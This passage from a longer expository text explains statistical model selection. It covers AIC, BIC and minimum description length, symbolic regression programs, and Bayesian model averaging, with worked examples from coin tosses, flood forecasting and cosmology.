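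AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data from the same source. In large samples, each fitted parameter makes the log-likelihood about 1 higher on average than it would be on new data. Subtracting the number of fitted parameters from the log-likelihood corrects for this, and multiplying the result by −2 gives AIC.

BIC approximates −2 times the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) gives the derivation. With plenty of data, the likelihood has a narrow peak around the best-fitting values, and the prior is nearly constant across it. The peak's width in each direction shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The marginal likelihood is therefore roughly the maximum likelihood, L, multiplied by 1/√N for each parameter, and taking −2 times the logarithm gives BIC. The approximation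 omits terms that do not grow with N, including those that depend on the width of the prior.

The coin that landed heads seven times in ten shows what these scores do:

| Model | k | ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | −2.14 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Unknown bias | 1 | −1.32 | 4.64 | 4.94 |

The fair coin wins on both. The difference in BIC implies that its marginal likelihood is 1.39 times that of the unknown-bias model, and the exact figure with the even prior was 1.29. But when the tosser was sure that any bias favoured heads, the exact ratio fell to 0.73 and the unknown-bias model won. BIC stays the same because it has no term for the prior. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023) criticise BIC for this reason in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, arguing that it is not a robust substitute for the marginal likelihood without a well-motivated prior.

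AIC and BIC can also disagree with each other. With 1,000 data points, an extra parameter must multiply the likelihood by about 2.7 to improve AIC, but by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) to improve BIC. In large samples of any size, an unneeded parameter improves AIC about 16% of the time. With 1,000 points, it improves BIC less than 1% of the time. Someone who wants good predictions may therefore reasonably pick a different model from the same front than someone who wants the most probable model.

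Both scores need a shared parametrisation because they measure complexity by counting parameters, and the count depends on how we write the model. For example, renaming the overfitted polynomial z removes its five coefficients and lowers AIC by 10 without changing any prediction. The coefficients still came from the data, but the formula y = z doesn't show this. Parameters can also differ in how much flexibility they add. The curve y = a sin(bx) has two parameters, like a straight line, but with large enough a and b it can pass as close as we like to almost any finite set of points. Counting works best for families such as polynomials, where the models are built from the same terms and differ only in how many they include.

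### The price of a longer formula

The minimum description length principle also charges for the structure of a formula. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, explains it in terms of sending a dataset to someone else. Instead of sending every measurement in full, we can send a formula and then the corrections needed to recover the measurements from its predictions. The best formula makes the whole message shortest:

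L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H)

L now stands for length. L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, meaning the formula and its parameter values, and L(D|H) is the length of the corrections. In an efficient code, L(D|H) equals the negative log-likelihood, so a better fit needs shorter corrections. Both lengths are in nats, a unit of information like the bit but based on natural logarithms, so accuracy and complexity are on the same scale.

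Desmond measures a formula's length by drawing it as a tree with one node for each operation, variable or parameter. The straight line θ₀ + θ₁x has five nodes: a plus sign, a multiplication sign, two parameters and x. It uses four different symbols (which Desmond calls operators), since both parameters count as the same symbol. If a formula has k nodes and n different symbols, there are nᵏ ways to fill the nodes, so specifying one of them takes k ln n nats. The line takes 5 ln 4, or 6.93 nats.

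The parameter values also add to the message's length. More digits make it longer, but rounding too much worsens the fit, so Desmond uses the rounding that minimises the total length. A formula that only works with finely tuned parameters therefore needs a longer message than one that tolerates rough values.

Replacing x with x times x gives θ₀ + θ₁x². The formula has two more nodes and no new symbols, so the penalty for its structure rises by 2 ln 4, or 2.77 nats. Other penalties aside, the likelihood must rise by a factor of 16 for the longer formula to score better. A new symbol raises the penalty for every node. The formula θ₀ + θ₁xˣ also has seven nodes, but it needs a fifth symbol for a general power, so the likelihood would have to rise by a factor of 76.

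Desmond shows that choosing the shortest message amounts to choosing the most probable formula under a prior that makes structurally complex formulas less probable. For formulas with four symbols, each extra node divides the prior probability by four. The code therefore sets how much accuracy must improve to justify extra complexity, which the Pareto front left open.

### Searching for equations

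Symbolic regression programs search for a formula that fits a dataset, instead of only estimating the coefficients in a formula a scientist has chosen. Most use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the formulas that have done best so far. The result is usually a Pareto front of formulas, from which the program or its user must pick one.

According to Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, the widely used program PySR picks the "elbow" of the front, roughly the point beyond which further simplification reduces accuracy the most. If we define the elbow as the model with the largest fall in error per added assumption, B is the elbow among A, B and D, because error falls by 1.5 points per assumption from A to B but only by 0.32 from B to D.

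The elbow rule violates Arrow's independence condition. Suppose someone invents a model F with 3 assumptions and an error of 2.2%. F becomes the elbow, and the step to B now starts from F and removes only 0.2 points, so D ranks above B even though neither model has changed. The rule also cannot choose the simplest model on the front, because its improvement can't be measured without a simpler model.

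Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested how much this matters. They generated data from a straight line, y = −2.3 + 4.1x, and from a constant, y = 31. For each, they used 10, 100 and 1,000 data points and four levels of noise, with standard deviations from 0.05 to 50. They compared PySR on its default settings with the Bayesian machine scientist, a program that searches for the formula with the highest posterior probability.

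| True relation | PySR | Bayesian machine scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Line, low noise | Finds the line | Finds the line |
| Line, high noise | Overfits badly, even with many data | Sometimes chooses too simple a formula, with little loss |
| Constant | Wrong in all 12 cases | Right in all 12 cases |

When the Bayesian program chose too simple a formula, the resulting error was very small compared with the noise, so the true formula would have predicted hardly any better. PySR's failure on the constant follows from the elbow rule, since a constant is the simplest possible formula. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also point out that judging formulas by their best fit amounts to a prior favouring extra parameters. Compared with BIC, each parameter multiplies a formula's probability by √N, or about 32 with 1,000 data points.

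The test has limits. Both true relations are very simple, which helps any method that favours simplicity. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also helped to develop the Bayesian program. In addition, PySR users do not have to accept the elbow. For example, Behmer, Ho and colleagues (2026) used PySR in *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman-α Forest Emulator* but took the most accurate formula on the front for their main results.

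A program may also fail to find the best formula. Desmond instead tries every formula up to a certain complexity and ranks them by description length. He compared this exhaustive search with five other programs on 100,000 noise-free points from an undisclosed function. The other programs found the best formulas with up to five nodes. At seven nodes, only the exhaustive search found a far more accurate formula, θ₁θ₀^(x²), with θ₀ = 0.6065 and θ₁ = 0.3989. These values are almost exactly 1/√e and 1/√(2π), which makes the formula the standard bell curve. One other program, Operon, found the curve in a needlessly long version with eleven nodes, and PySR did not find it.

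This is a single benchmark, and because the data had no noise, it hardly tests how to trade accuracy against simplicity. It shows that the program may miss the best model and so leave it off the front. Exhaustive search avoids this problem but is practical only for short formulas, because searching all formulas of up to ten nodes takes about 200 hours of processor time, and the time grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

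Desmond also applied the method to the expansion of the universe. In the standard theory, the Friedmann equation relates the expansion rate H to the redshift z, a measure of how much the universe has stretched since the light we observe set out. The equation's simplest form has seven nodes. For 32 measurements based on the ages of galaxies, the formula with the shortest description was H² = θ₀(1 + z)², which has five nodes. Its description was 7.12 nats shorter than the Friedmann equation's, making it about 1,240 times as probable. For 1,590 exploding stars, the formula with the shortest description was H² = θ₀(1 + z)^(1+z), which also has five nodes and was 136 times as probable as the Friedmann equation.

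On the first dataset, 38 formulas scored better than the Friedmann equation, and on the second, 36 did. Desmond does not conclude that the standard theory is wrong. The winning formulas behave almost identically to the Friedmann equation over the range of the data, and when data are limited, the penalty for complexity outweighs small differences in fit. The Friedmann equation also follows from a theory of gravity that explains much else, but a score based only on these measurements gives it no credit for that.

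### Where the judgement went

A description length is a single number in units of information, but it is less objective than it looks because someone must first decide which symbols are available. If the list includes the tangent, tan(x) has two nodes and a description length of 1.39 nats. If the list includes only sine, cosine and division, the same function must be written as sin(x)/cos(x), which takes 6.93 nats. The first version is 256 times as probable under the prior, although the predictions are identical. This is a mild form of the trick that reduced any theory to one symbol. Fixing the list in advance limits the trick but doesn't show that the list is right.

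The code used to measure a formula's complexity is also a choice. The formulas sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) contain the same symbols the same number of times, so a code that only counts symbols gives them the same length. A physicist would expect the first to be far more common in nature. Bartlett and colleagues therefore trained a simple language model on well-known scientific equations and used it to give familiar arrangements of symbols a higher prior probability. The Bayesian machine scientist's prior also comes from a collection of published formulas, but it reflects only how often each operation appears. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo admit that their prior is in a sense arbitrary, but defend it because it is explicit, so others can examine and change it.

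These choices can decide which formula wins when there are few data. Desmond looked for the formula behind cosmic inflation, a burst of expansion just after the Big Bang, using effectively three measured numbers. With the standard code, the winner was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the field that drives inflation. Desmond considers it unlikely to come from any sensible theory of particle physics. When he switched to a prior learned from a catalogue of published inflation theories, the winner became θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) with one list of symbols and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) with another. These formulas look more reasonable, but partly because the prior gives higher probability to formulas that resemble those theorists had already proposed.

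More data make the prior less important. The prior penalizes two extra nodes in a formula with four symbols by 2.77 nats, whether there are ten measurements or ten million. If each measurement favours the longer formula by 0.01 nats on average, about 277 measurements will offset that penalty. But more data cannot determine how accuracy should be defined. Behmer and colleagues used PySR to approximate an emulator, a fast statistical substitute for slow simulations, that predicts how intergalactic gas absorbs light from distant quasars. They found formulas that reproduced the emulator's values well but gave unreliable slopes, the rates at which the prediction changes with each parameter. Forecasts of how precisely a future survey could measure those parameters depend on the slopes. Scoring slopes as well as values led to formulas with reliable slopes for 9 of the 11 parameters at the redshift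 they examined.

Even after the symbols, the prior and the measure of accuracy are settled, the best-scoring formula may be only slightly ahead of the others. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo report that above a certain level of noise, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. Near that level, many formulas have almost the same description length but describe the data in different ways. The researchers say this is the norm for real datasets, and they recommend averaging over many formulas for prediction because the top one may then have only a small share of the posterior probability.

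## How Bayesian model averaging works and why it is recommended

The recommendation to average models rests on the law of total probability. If exactly one of several possibilities holds, the probability of an event is a weighted average of its probabilities under each possibility, where the weights are the probabilities of the possibilities themselves. BMA applies this law with models as the possibilities.

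### Deriving the average

Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the candidate models, D the data so far and y a future observation. The bar in p(y | D) means "given". If one of the candidates is true, then:

p(y | D) = Σₖ p(y | Mₖ, D) × p(Mₖ | D)

This is the BMA formula. The first factor is the forecast of model k, and the second is its posterior probability, which acts as its weight. Bayes' theorem supplies the weights, as it did for the two coin models:

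p(Mₖ | D) = p(D | Mₖ) × p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(D | Mⱼ) × p(Mⱼ)

Here p(D | Mₖ) is the marginal likelihood of model k and p(Mₖ) is its prior probability.

Each model's forecast already averages over its parameter values, weighted by their posterior. Steel therefore describes BMA as the usual Bayesian treatment of an unknown, extended to the choice of model. Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, express the same idea as one large model that draws a candidate from the prior over models, then parameter values from that candidate's prior, and then the data. BMA is ordinary Bayesian prediction within this large model.

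Suppose three models forecast whether a river will flood a warehouse tomorrow. They have equal prior probabilities, and their marginal likelihoods are in the ratio 5:3:2.

| Model | Prior | Relative marginal likelihood | Weight | Probability of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1/3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Snowmelt | 1/3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Tide | 1/3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The BMA forecast is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.61.

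### What it costs to use the top model

A forecaster who accepts these weights believes the probability of a flood is 0.61. Announcing 0.61 has an expected log score of 0.61 × ln 0.61 + 0.39 × ln 0.39 = −0.67. Announcing the rainfall model's 0.9 has an expected score of 0.61 × ln 0.9 + 0.39 × ln 0.1 = −0.96. The forecaster therefore expects to lose about 0.29 nats by selecting the most probable model instead of averaging.

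That figure combines a likely small loss with less likely large gains:

| If this model is true | Weight | Expected gain from averaging instead of using the rainfall model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 0.5 | −0.21 |
| Snowmelt | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Tide | 0.2 | 1.01 |

Averaging is therefore the worse choice half the time, but it does better overall because a forecast of 0.9 does badly when the true probability is 0.4 or 0.2. Using the snowmelt model instead of averaging would add only 0.09 nats to the expected loss, since its forecast of 0.4 is closer to the averaged forecast of 0.61. The most probable model is therefore not the best single model to use for this forecast.

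Selecting a single model can cost nothing when the forecast is used only for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a flood would destroy stock worth £100,000, and moving the stock costs £50,000. The owner should move it if the probability of a flood is above 0.5. The average's forecast of 0.61 and the rainfall model's forecast of 0.9 are both above 0.5, so the owner moves the stock either way. If moving costs £70,000, the threshold rises to 0.7. An owner who uses the rainfall model then spends £70,000 to move the stock. An owner who uses the average leaves it and accepts an expected loss of £61,000, so selecting the rainfall model costs an expected £9,000.

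### The argument and its proof

The general argument for BMA has four premises:

1. One of the candidate models is true.
2. The priors, over models and over their parameters, express what the forecaster believes.
3. The forecaster's goal is the best expected score.
4. Computing is free.

Conclusion: no single model has a better expected score than the average.

The proof for the log score is short. By the first two premises, the BMA forecast p(y) is the probability that the forecaster should give to each outcome y. Let q(y) be any other forecast. The expected advantage of p over q is:

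Σ p(y) ln p(y) − Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

For any positive number u, ln u is at most u − 1. Replacing ln(q(y)/p(y)) with q(y)/p(y) − 1 therefore shows that the advantage is at least −Σ [q(y) − p(y)], which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. So the advantage is never negative for any forecast q, including that of any single model, and it is zero only if the two forecasts are identical.

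Fragoso and Louzada Neto credit the comparison with single models to Madigan and Raftery's 1994 paper. A similar result holds for squared error. If the probability of a flood is p, forecasting q adds (q − p)² to the expected squared error, so forecasting 0.9 when the probability is 0.61 adds 0.084.

Much of the argument depends on the word "expected", which refers to the forecaster's own probabilities. Steel (2022), in *Bayesian Model Averaging and some applications*, states explicitly that BMA predicts at least as well as any single model if the three-stage process generated the data. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, calls that condition a strong assumption.

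A weaker result holds even if none of the models is true. Because the logarithm is concave, the log score of the weighted average forecast is always at least the weighted average of the models' log scores. In the example, the average forecast scores −0.49 if the river floods, while the models' scores average −0.65. If it does not flood, the figures are −0.94 and −1.35. Whatever the outcome, averaging scores at least as well as picking a model at random according to the weights would score on average. This does not show that averaging beats picking the best model.

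### A guarantee over many forecasts

A forecaster who makes a long series of predictions has another reason to average. A model's marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gave to each observation after learning from the earlier ones. The logarithm of the marginal likelihood is therefore the model's total log score over the series.

The average gives the series a probability equal to the sum of the models' marginal likelihoods, each multiplied by its prior weight. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. If the true model has prior weight w, then:

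probability under the average ≥ w × probability under the true model

Taking logarithms shows that the average's total log score falls short of the true model's by at most ln(1/w). With three equally weighted models, the limit is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, however many forecasts are made. With 1,000 equally weighted models, it is 6.9 nats. In the coin example, the average was 0.12 nats behind the fair-coin model after ten tosses, against a limit of 0.69.

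The limit holds for every possible series, not just on average. The proof does not depend on the "true" model being true, so the average also stays within ln(1/w) of any other candidate with prior weight w.

Selecting a single model has a much weaker guarantee than averaging. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, studied a forecaster who, before each prediction, picks the model with the largest product of prior weight and likelihood. They assumed a list of models without free parameters, one of them true, and added up the expected squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities. An earlier theorem by Ray Solomonoff limits this total to ln(1/w) for averaging, where w is the true model's prior weight. Poland and Hutter proved a limit of 21/w for selection. If w is 1/1,000, the limits are 6.9 for averaging and 21,000 for selection.

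These are upper limits, but one of their examples shows that selection can do nearly this badly. The example has 1,000 equally probable models. The true model predicts an endless series of ones. Each of the other 999 predicts ones until its own switching point, a different step from 1 to 999, and zeros from then on. At each of the first 999 steps, one surviving model predicts an immediate switch, and all the survivors are still equally probable. A forecaster who breaks these ties unluckily could pick that model every time and be wrong 999 times in a row.

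Poland and Hutter also considered a more careful selection method, which compares the best model for each possible next digit. This method gives both digits a probability of 0.5 at all 999 steps, so its total squared error is about 500. Model averaging gives a switch a probability of 1/1,000 at the first step, and its total squared error stays below 1.3.

Selecting a single model can fail under the log score after just one observation. Suppose a coin is fair, but a forecaster starts with equal priors on two models, one in which the coin is fair and one in which it always lands tails. If the first toss is tails, the always-tails model has a posterior probability of 2/3. A forecaster who selects it gives heads a probability of zero and scores minus infinity if the next toss is heads. Averaging the two models gives heads a probability of 1/6.

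The gap is often smaller in practice. Another of Poland and Hutter's examples has a fair coin and many coins with ever smaller biases as the candidates. The total error of selection is again roughly proportional to 1/w, but it builds up in tiny amounts over an extremely long time, which they consider tolerable. They also cite proofs that the error shrinks quickly for independent observations from a fixed source, if the prior weights decrease fast enough along the list of models.

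### Vague priors on parameters

Scientists can easily violate the premise about beliefs by accident. They often choose a very wide prior when estimating a parameter so that the data will determine the estimate, but in model comparison such a prior can determine the result in advance.

Turyshev (2026), in *Sector-Resolved Bayesian Model Averaging for DESI-Era Cosmology*, uses an identity that shows why:

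ln (marginal likelihood) = average log-likelihood over the posterior − divergence of the posterior from the prior

The first term measures fit, and the divergence measures how much the data narrowed the prior. A wider prior leaves the fit almost unchanged but increases the divergence, so the marginal likelihood falls.

A regression with one possible predictor shows the size of the effect. Clyde and George describe a common prior in which the slope has mean zero and a variance g times the sampling variance of its estimate. Let n be the number of observations and R² the share of the variation that the predictor explains. The Bayes factor, meaning the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, for including the predictor is:

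(1 + g)^((n − 2)/2) / (1 + g(1 − R²))^((n − 1)/2)

Suppose n is 100 and R² is 0.10, which a conventional test would count as strong evidence for the predictor (p ≈ 0.001). With equal prior probabilities for the two models, the results are:

| Prior standard deviation of the slope | g | Bayes factor | Weight of the model with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 standard errors | 100 | 17 | 0.95 |
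| 100 standard errors | 10,000 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 standard errors | 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

In the model that has the predictor, the prior hardly affects the slope, which is 99% of its ordinary estimate in the first row and even closer to it in the others. But the model's weight falls from 0.95 to 0.16 as the prior widens, which changes the averaged forecast. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which a wide enough prior gives the simplest model the most weight regardless of the data.

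Mattei demonstrates this with ozone measurements from New York. The candidate models were the eight regressions that can be built from wind speed, maximum temperature and solar radiation. As g became very large, the posterior probability that each variable mattered fell towards zero, as if all three were useless.

The widest prior in the table represents ignorance poorly, because it assigns a probability above 99% to the true slope being more than ten standard errors from zero. Hardly anyone would believe that, and the theorem about expected scores holds only for a forecaster who does.

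One remedy, which Steel recommends, is to give g a prior of its own, so that the data help to set it. Mattei reports that three automatic ways of choosing g all avoided the paradox in the ozone example. Another remedy is to use some of the data to turn a vague prior into a definite one, and compute the marginal likelihood from the rest. This takes a lot of computing and works poorly with few observations. In a 2011 survey quoted by Mattei, many senior statisticians felt that the choice of priors for comparing models was still "wide open".

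### Equal priors and near-duplicate models

Giving every model the same prior probability can still favour one kind of model, because the priors depend on how the list was drawn up. Suppose a colleague adds two slightly different versions of the tide model, which fit equally well and also give a flood a probability of 0.2. With equal priors on all five models, the tide models' combined weight rises from 0.2 to 6/14 without any new information about the river. The averaged forecast falls from 0.61 to 0.49, so the owner whose threshold is 0.5 would leave the stock where it is.

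In regression, the list often includes every possible subset of the predictors. Clyde and George point out that equal priors on these subsets amount to expecting half of the predictors to matter. With 100 predictors, the prior probability that between 40 and 60 of them belong in the model is about 96%, which is very different from the belief of a scientist who suspects that only five matter. Equal priors can also put too much probability on clusters of similar models when predictors are strongly correlated, because swapping one predictor for another produces almost the same model.

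One solution is to divide the prior among ideas first and then among the versions of each idea. If the tide idea keeps its prior of 1/3 and its three versions share it, the forecast stays at 0.61. Turyshev proposes this for cosmology, where an odd pattern in the data could come from the recent expansion of the universe, physics in the early universe or errors in calibrating exploding stars. Theorists may have published many models of one kind and few of another, so Turyshev gives a prior probability to each combination of these causes and divides it among the models that use that combination. Copying a model then doesn't change the conclusions about causes.

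Even with grouping, the weights still depend partly on which models are listed. A group's marginal likelihood is the average over its members, so adding a version that fits badly lowers the weight of the whole group. Researchers must also decide which models count as versions of the same idea. Turyshev accepts this and asks them to declare the groups in advance and test other ways of forming them.

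Many users of BMA give such choices little attention. In their review, Fragoso and Louzada Neto created a separate category for articles that neither stated their priors over models nor gave a reference for them.

### Other goals and limited computing

The premise about expected score fits a forecaster, but not everyone who compares models. Mattei notes that selection is best under a loss that counts only whether one has named the true model, while BMA is best under squared error. Clyde and George add that selection can help test a theory or narrow many speculative models down to one useful one. Deciding which theory to accept may be a different task from any of these.

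Computing can be a serious obstacle because k possible predictors produce 2ᵏ candidate regressions. Steel cites 100 predictors as an upper figure for studies of economic growth, which gives more than 10³⁰ models. Genetics can involve 100,000 predictors and more than 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ models.

There are too many candidate models for a computer to evaluate them all, so statisticians sample them. A standard method starts from one model and repeatedly proposes a neighbour, for example by adding or dropping a predictor. It accepts or rejects each proposal using a rule that ensures that, in the long run, it spends time at each model in proportion to its posterior probability. Steel reports that advanced versions work with tens of thousands of predictors and concludes that there is "no need to avoid" large candidate sets.

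Leaving models out does limited harm if their combined weight is small. For example, omitting models with a combined weight of 0.02 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.02. With 10³⁰ models, however, it is difficult to know the combined weight of those the search never reached.

Sampling over models works best when each marginal likelihood has an exact formula, as it does for regressions with the prior described above. Without one, estimating a single marginal likelihood may require a long simulation. Turyshev asks for at least three independent runs, whose log Bayes factors should agree to within 0.2. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* notes that in many cases nobody can compute the average and even a good approximation takes a lot of computation, so forecasters often use the most probable model instead.

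Selecting a single model by posterior probability still requires some of this work, because the forecaster must compare marginal likelihoods. The clearest saving comes afterwards, when each new prediction requires running only one model. This matters little for a regression, but it matters a great deal if the model is a simulation that takes a week to run.

### When averaging and selecting coincide

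If the top model has a weight of 0.99, its probability for any event differs from the average by at most 0.01. More data often produce such a weight, because each observation multiplies the ratio between two models' weights. Suppose the rainfall model is true and gains an average of 0.05 nats of log-likelihood per observation on each rival. Over 100 more observations, the ratio of its weight to each rival's typically grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The weights go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to roughly 0.993, 0.004 and 0.003. If the three models made the same flood forecasts as before, the average would be 0.896, close to the rainfall model's 0.9.

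*Bayesian Model Averaging in Astrophysics* (Parkinson and Liddle, 2013) describes a simulation in which researchers generated artificial observations of galaxy clusters from one model of the gas inside them, then analysed the data with that model and a rival. With data simulated for the telescopes of the time, the two models had equal marginal likelihoods, so BMA gave their estimates equal weight. With data simulated for the next generation of instruments, the true model's marginal likelihood was so much higher that its estimate and the average were indistinguishable.

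Mattei offers a rough estimate of how much averaging improves the log score of a typical new observation:

gain ≈ −ln (weight of the top model) / n

With a top weight of 0.5 and 100 observations, the gain is only about 0.007 nats. The estimate comes from comparing guaranteed minimum scores, so it is reliable only if the actual scores are close to those minimums.

This is far below the 0.29 nats in the flood example, but the two figures measure different things. Mattei's estimate is for new cases from the same source as the old ones. Models that still have similar weights after 100 observations must have predicted those observations about equally well in total, so they probably won't differ much on similar cases. For a case unlike the old ones, such as the Challenger launch, averaging can matter much more than the formula implies.

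A weight near 1 also shows only that a model has much more support than the other candidates. If none of them is true, that model may still predict badly. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) calls BMA flawed in that situation.

### Equal priors in cosmology

Cosmologists have used BMA on questions where theory gives little guidance about priors. One is the nature of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Its main property is w, the ratio of its pressure to its density. In the simplest model, the cosmological constant, w is exactly −1. Other models let w be a different constant or change over time.

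Parkinson and Liddle reviewed studies that averaged over models of dark energy, of the curvature of space and of the density variations in the early universe. All of the studies gave the models equal prior probabilities, because the researchers saw no reason to favour one in advance. The data were too weak to distinguish the models by fit, so the marginal likelihoods, and therefore the weights, depended mostly on the penalty for spreading a prior over extra parameters. As a result, the models with the fewest parameters dominated the averages.

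Averaging usually widens the reported uncertainty, as in Draper's analysis of the Challenger data. For dark energy, averaging could narrow the uncertainty because the cosmological constant had a high weight and allows only one value of w. The narrower range was correct if the cosmological constant deserved its weight, but that weight depended partly on the width chosen for its rivals' priors.

The studies of curvature show how much the choice of prior matters. They analysed models of a curved universe with two priors, one on the amount of curvature and the other on its logarithm. With the same data, the first prior put curved universes at a significant disadvantage compared with the second.

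The exception was the early universe, where the simplest model fixes the spectral index at exactly 1, meaning that density variations are equally strong at all scales. With data from the WMAP satellite alone, most of the models had similar marginal likelihoods, and the simplest one contributed substantially to the average. When the researchers added finer measurements and a galaxy survey, the data came close to ruling that model out. Its contribution became almost negligible, even though the models had equal priors and extra parameters were penalized.

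The same issue has come up again with measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies. According to Turyshev, when the DESI team combined its data with the cosmic microwave background, it found a preference of about 3.1 standard deviations for dark energy that changes over time. Bayesian analyses of similar data mildly favour the cosmological constant. Turyshev argues that the two results are compatible because the first concerns how well each model can fit the data, while the second also accounts for the prior range of the extra parameters.

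*The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (2026) compares eight models with equal priors and finds that the preferred model depends on the data used. DESI's measurements alone count against changing dark energy by a factor of about 4.5, while the Planck satellite's favour it by a factor of 2 to 3. When DESI's measurements are combined with a recent catalogue of exploding stars, the standard model with a cosmological constant has a posterior probability of about 15% and the model with changing dark energy about 3%.

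The model with changing dark energy has two extra parameters, with prior ranges of −3 to 1 and −3 to 2. If the priors are flat, halving both ranges would multiply that model's marginal likelihood by about four, as long as the narrower ranges still covered all the values that fit well. The standard model's lead over it would then shrink from about 5:1 to about 1.3:1.

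## What changes when none of the candidate models is true

The argument for BMA assumes that one of the candidate models is true, which is rarely the case for state-of-the-art models. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, write that all the models used in social science are false, and that a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any of them. Bürkner, Scholz and Radev (2022), in *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?*, expect the same in most quantitative sciences, except perhaps in parts of natural science. They add that a false model can still be useful. Even in physics, a Pareto front can include classical mechanics, which physicists know to be an approximation.

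BMA still produces weights that add up to 1 when none of the candidate models is true, so the forecaster cannot tell from the output that its premise has failed.

### Three situations

Statisticians distinguish three situations, following a 1994 textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. Yao and colleagues define them as follows:

- **M-closed:** one of the candidates is the true model, but nobody knows which.
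- **M-complete:** the forecaster has a model they believe, but it is outside the candidate set because it is too hard to compute with or to explain.
- **M-open:** the true model is outside the candidate set, and nobody can write it down.

An engineer who accepts quantum mechanics but designs a bridge with classical mechanics is in the M-complete situation. The engineer can use quantum mechanics to work out how large each simpler model's error would be, then choose the candidate with the best expected score under quantum mechanics. This choice does not require a probability that classical mechanics is true.

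Economists forecasting the price of oil are in the M-open situation. They have no trusted theory to check their models against, so they have to judge the models by the data alone.

### What a weight can mean

The posterior probability of a model is literally the probability that the model is true. A physicist would put this at about zero for classical mechanics, however useful the theory is. BMA gives a higher probability only by assuming that one of the candidates is true. Gelman and Shalizi compare the calculation to an agent who works for a scientist but, unlike the scientist, is certain that some version of the model is exactly right.

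BMA weights also do not measure the probability that a model is the best of the candidates, though finding the best model is a sensible goal. The astronomer David Hogg, quoted in *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging* (2011), describes this as the goal and says that "best" might mean best for prediction, explanation, message length or usefulness.

In an example from Yao and colleagues, eight candidate models each predict a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The true distribution has the same shape but is centred on 3.4, so the model centred on 3 is the nearest. If 100 measurements average 3.53, BMA with equal priors gives the model centred on 4 a weight of 0.95. But the average has a standard error of 0.1, so 3.53 is only weak evidence that the true centre is above 3.5. Someone who knew the shape of the distribution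 but had no prior view about its centre would give a probability of only 0.62 that 4 is the nearest candidate.

Another interpretation of the weights does not require any model to be true. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) treats the marginal likelihood as a record of how well a model has predicted so far. The model's weight is then that record adjusted for the prior. BMA's guarantee over a long series still holds, but it is of little use if every candidate predicts badly, and it does not rule out a much better combination of the models.

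### Why averaging turns into selecting

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a model's forecast is from the truth. If t(y) is the true probability of outcome y and p(y) is the model's probability, then:

KL(t, p) = Σ t(y) ln [t(y) / p(y)]

This is the log score that a forecaster expects to lose per observation by using the model instead of the truth.

Now take two models without free parameters, and n independent observations from a fixed source. Bayes' theorem gives:

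ln (weight₁ / weight₂) = ln (prior₁ / prior₂) + Σᵢ ln [p₁(yᵢ) / p₂(yᵢ)]

The prior term stays fixed, while the sum gains a term with every observation. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value under the truth, which is KL(t, p₂) − KL(t, p₁). Therefore, roughly:

weight₁ / weight₂ ≈ (prior₁ / prior₂) × exp(n × [KL(t, p₂) − KL(t, p₁)])

If model 1 is nearer to the truth, the exponent grows without limit as data accumulate, and the weight of model 1 approaches 1 even though the model is false. Under broad conditions, the same happens with models that have parameters. Each model's posterior concentrates on the parameter values that bring the model nearest to the truth, and the weights then depend on the remaining divergences.

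In the example with eight models, the divergence is 0.08 for the model centred on 3 and 0.18 for the model centred on 4. Over 100 observations, this gap of 0.1 nats per observation typically multiplies the ratio of their weights by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. By chance, the model centred on 4 still has a weight above 0.95 about 10% of the time after 100 observations, but less than 0.1% of the time after 1,000.

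A fixed blend of the two models, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, has a divergence of about 0.011, a seventh of the nearest model's. BMA moves away from this blend as data accumulate.

The weight can concentrate on one model even faster on a Pareto front, where models differ widely in accuracy. Take models B (4 assumptions, 2% error) and D (9 assumptions, 0.4% error) from the earlier example. Suppose that each model's forecast is a normal distribution with the right spread, and that each extra assumption halves the prior probability, so B starts out 32 times as probable as D. Each independent measurement favours D by ln(2/0.4), or 1.6 nats, on average. Three measurements are typically enough to outweigh B's prior advantage, and after ten, D is about 300,000 times as probable. Averaging here soon amounts to choosing the most accurate model, although Scorzato offers it as an alternative to choosing the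 simplest model that is precise enough.

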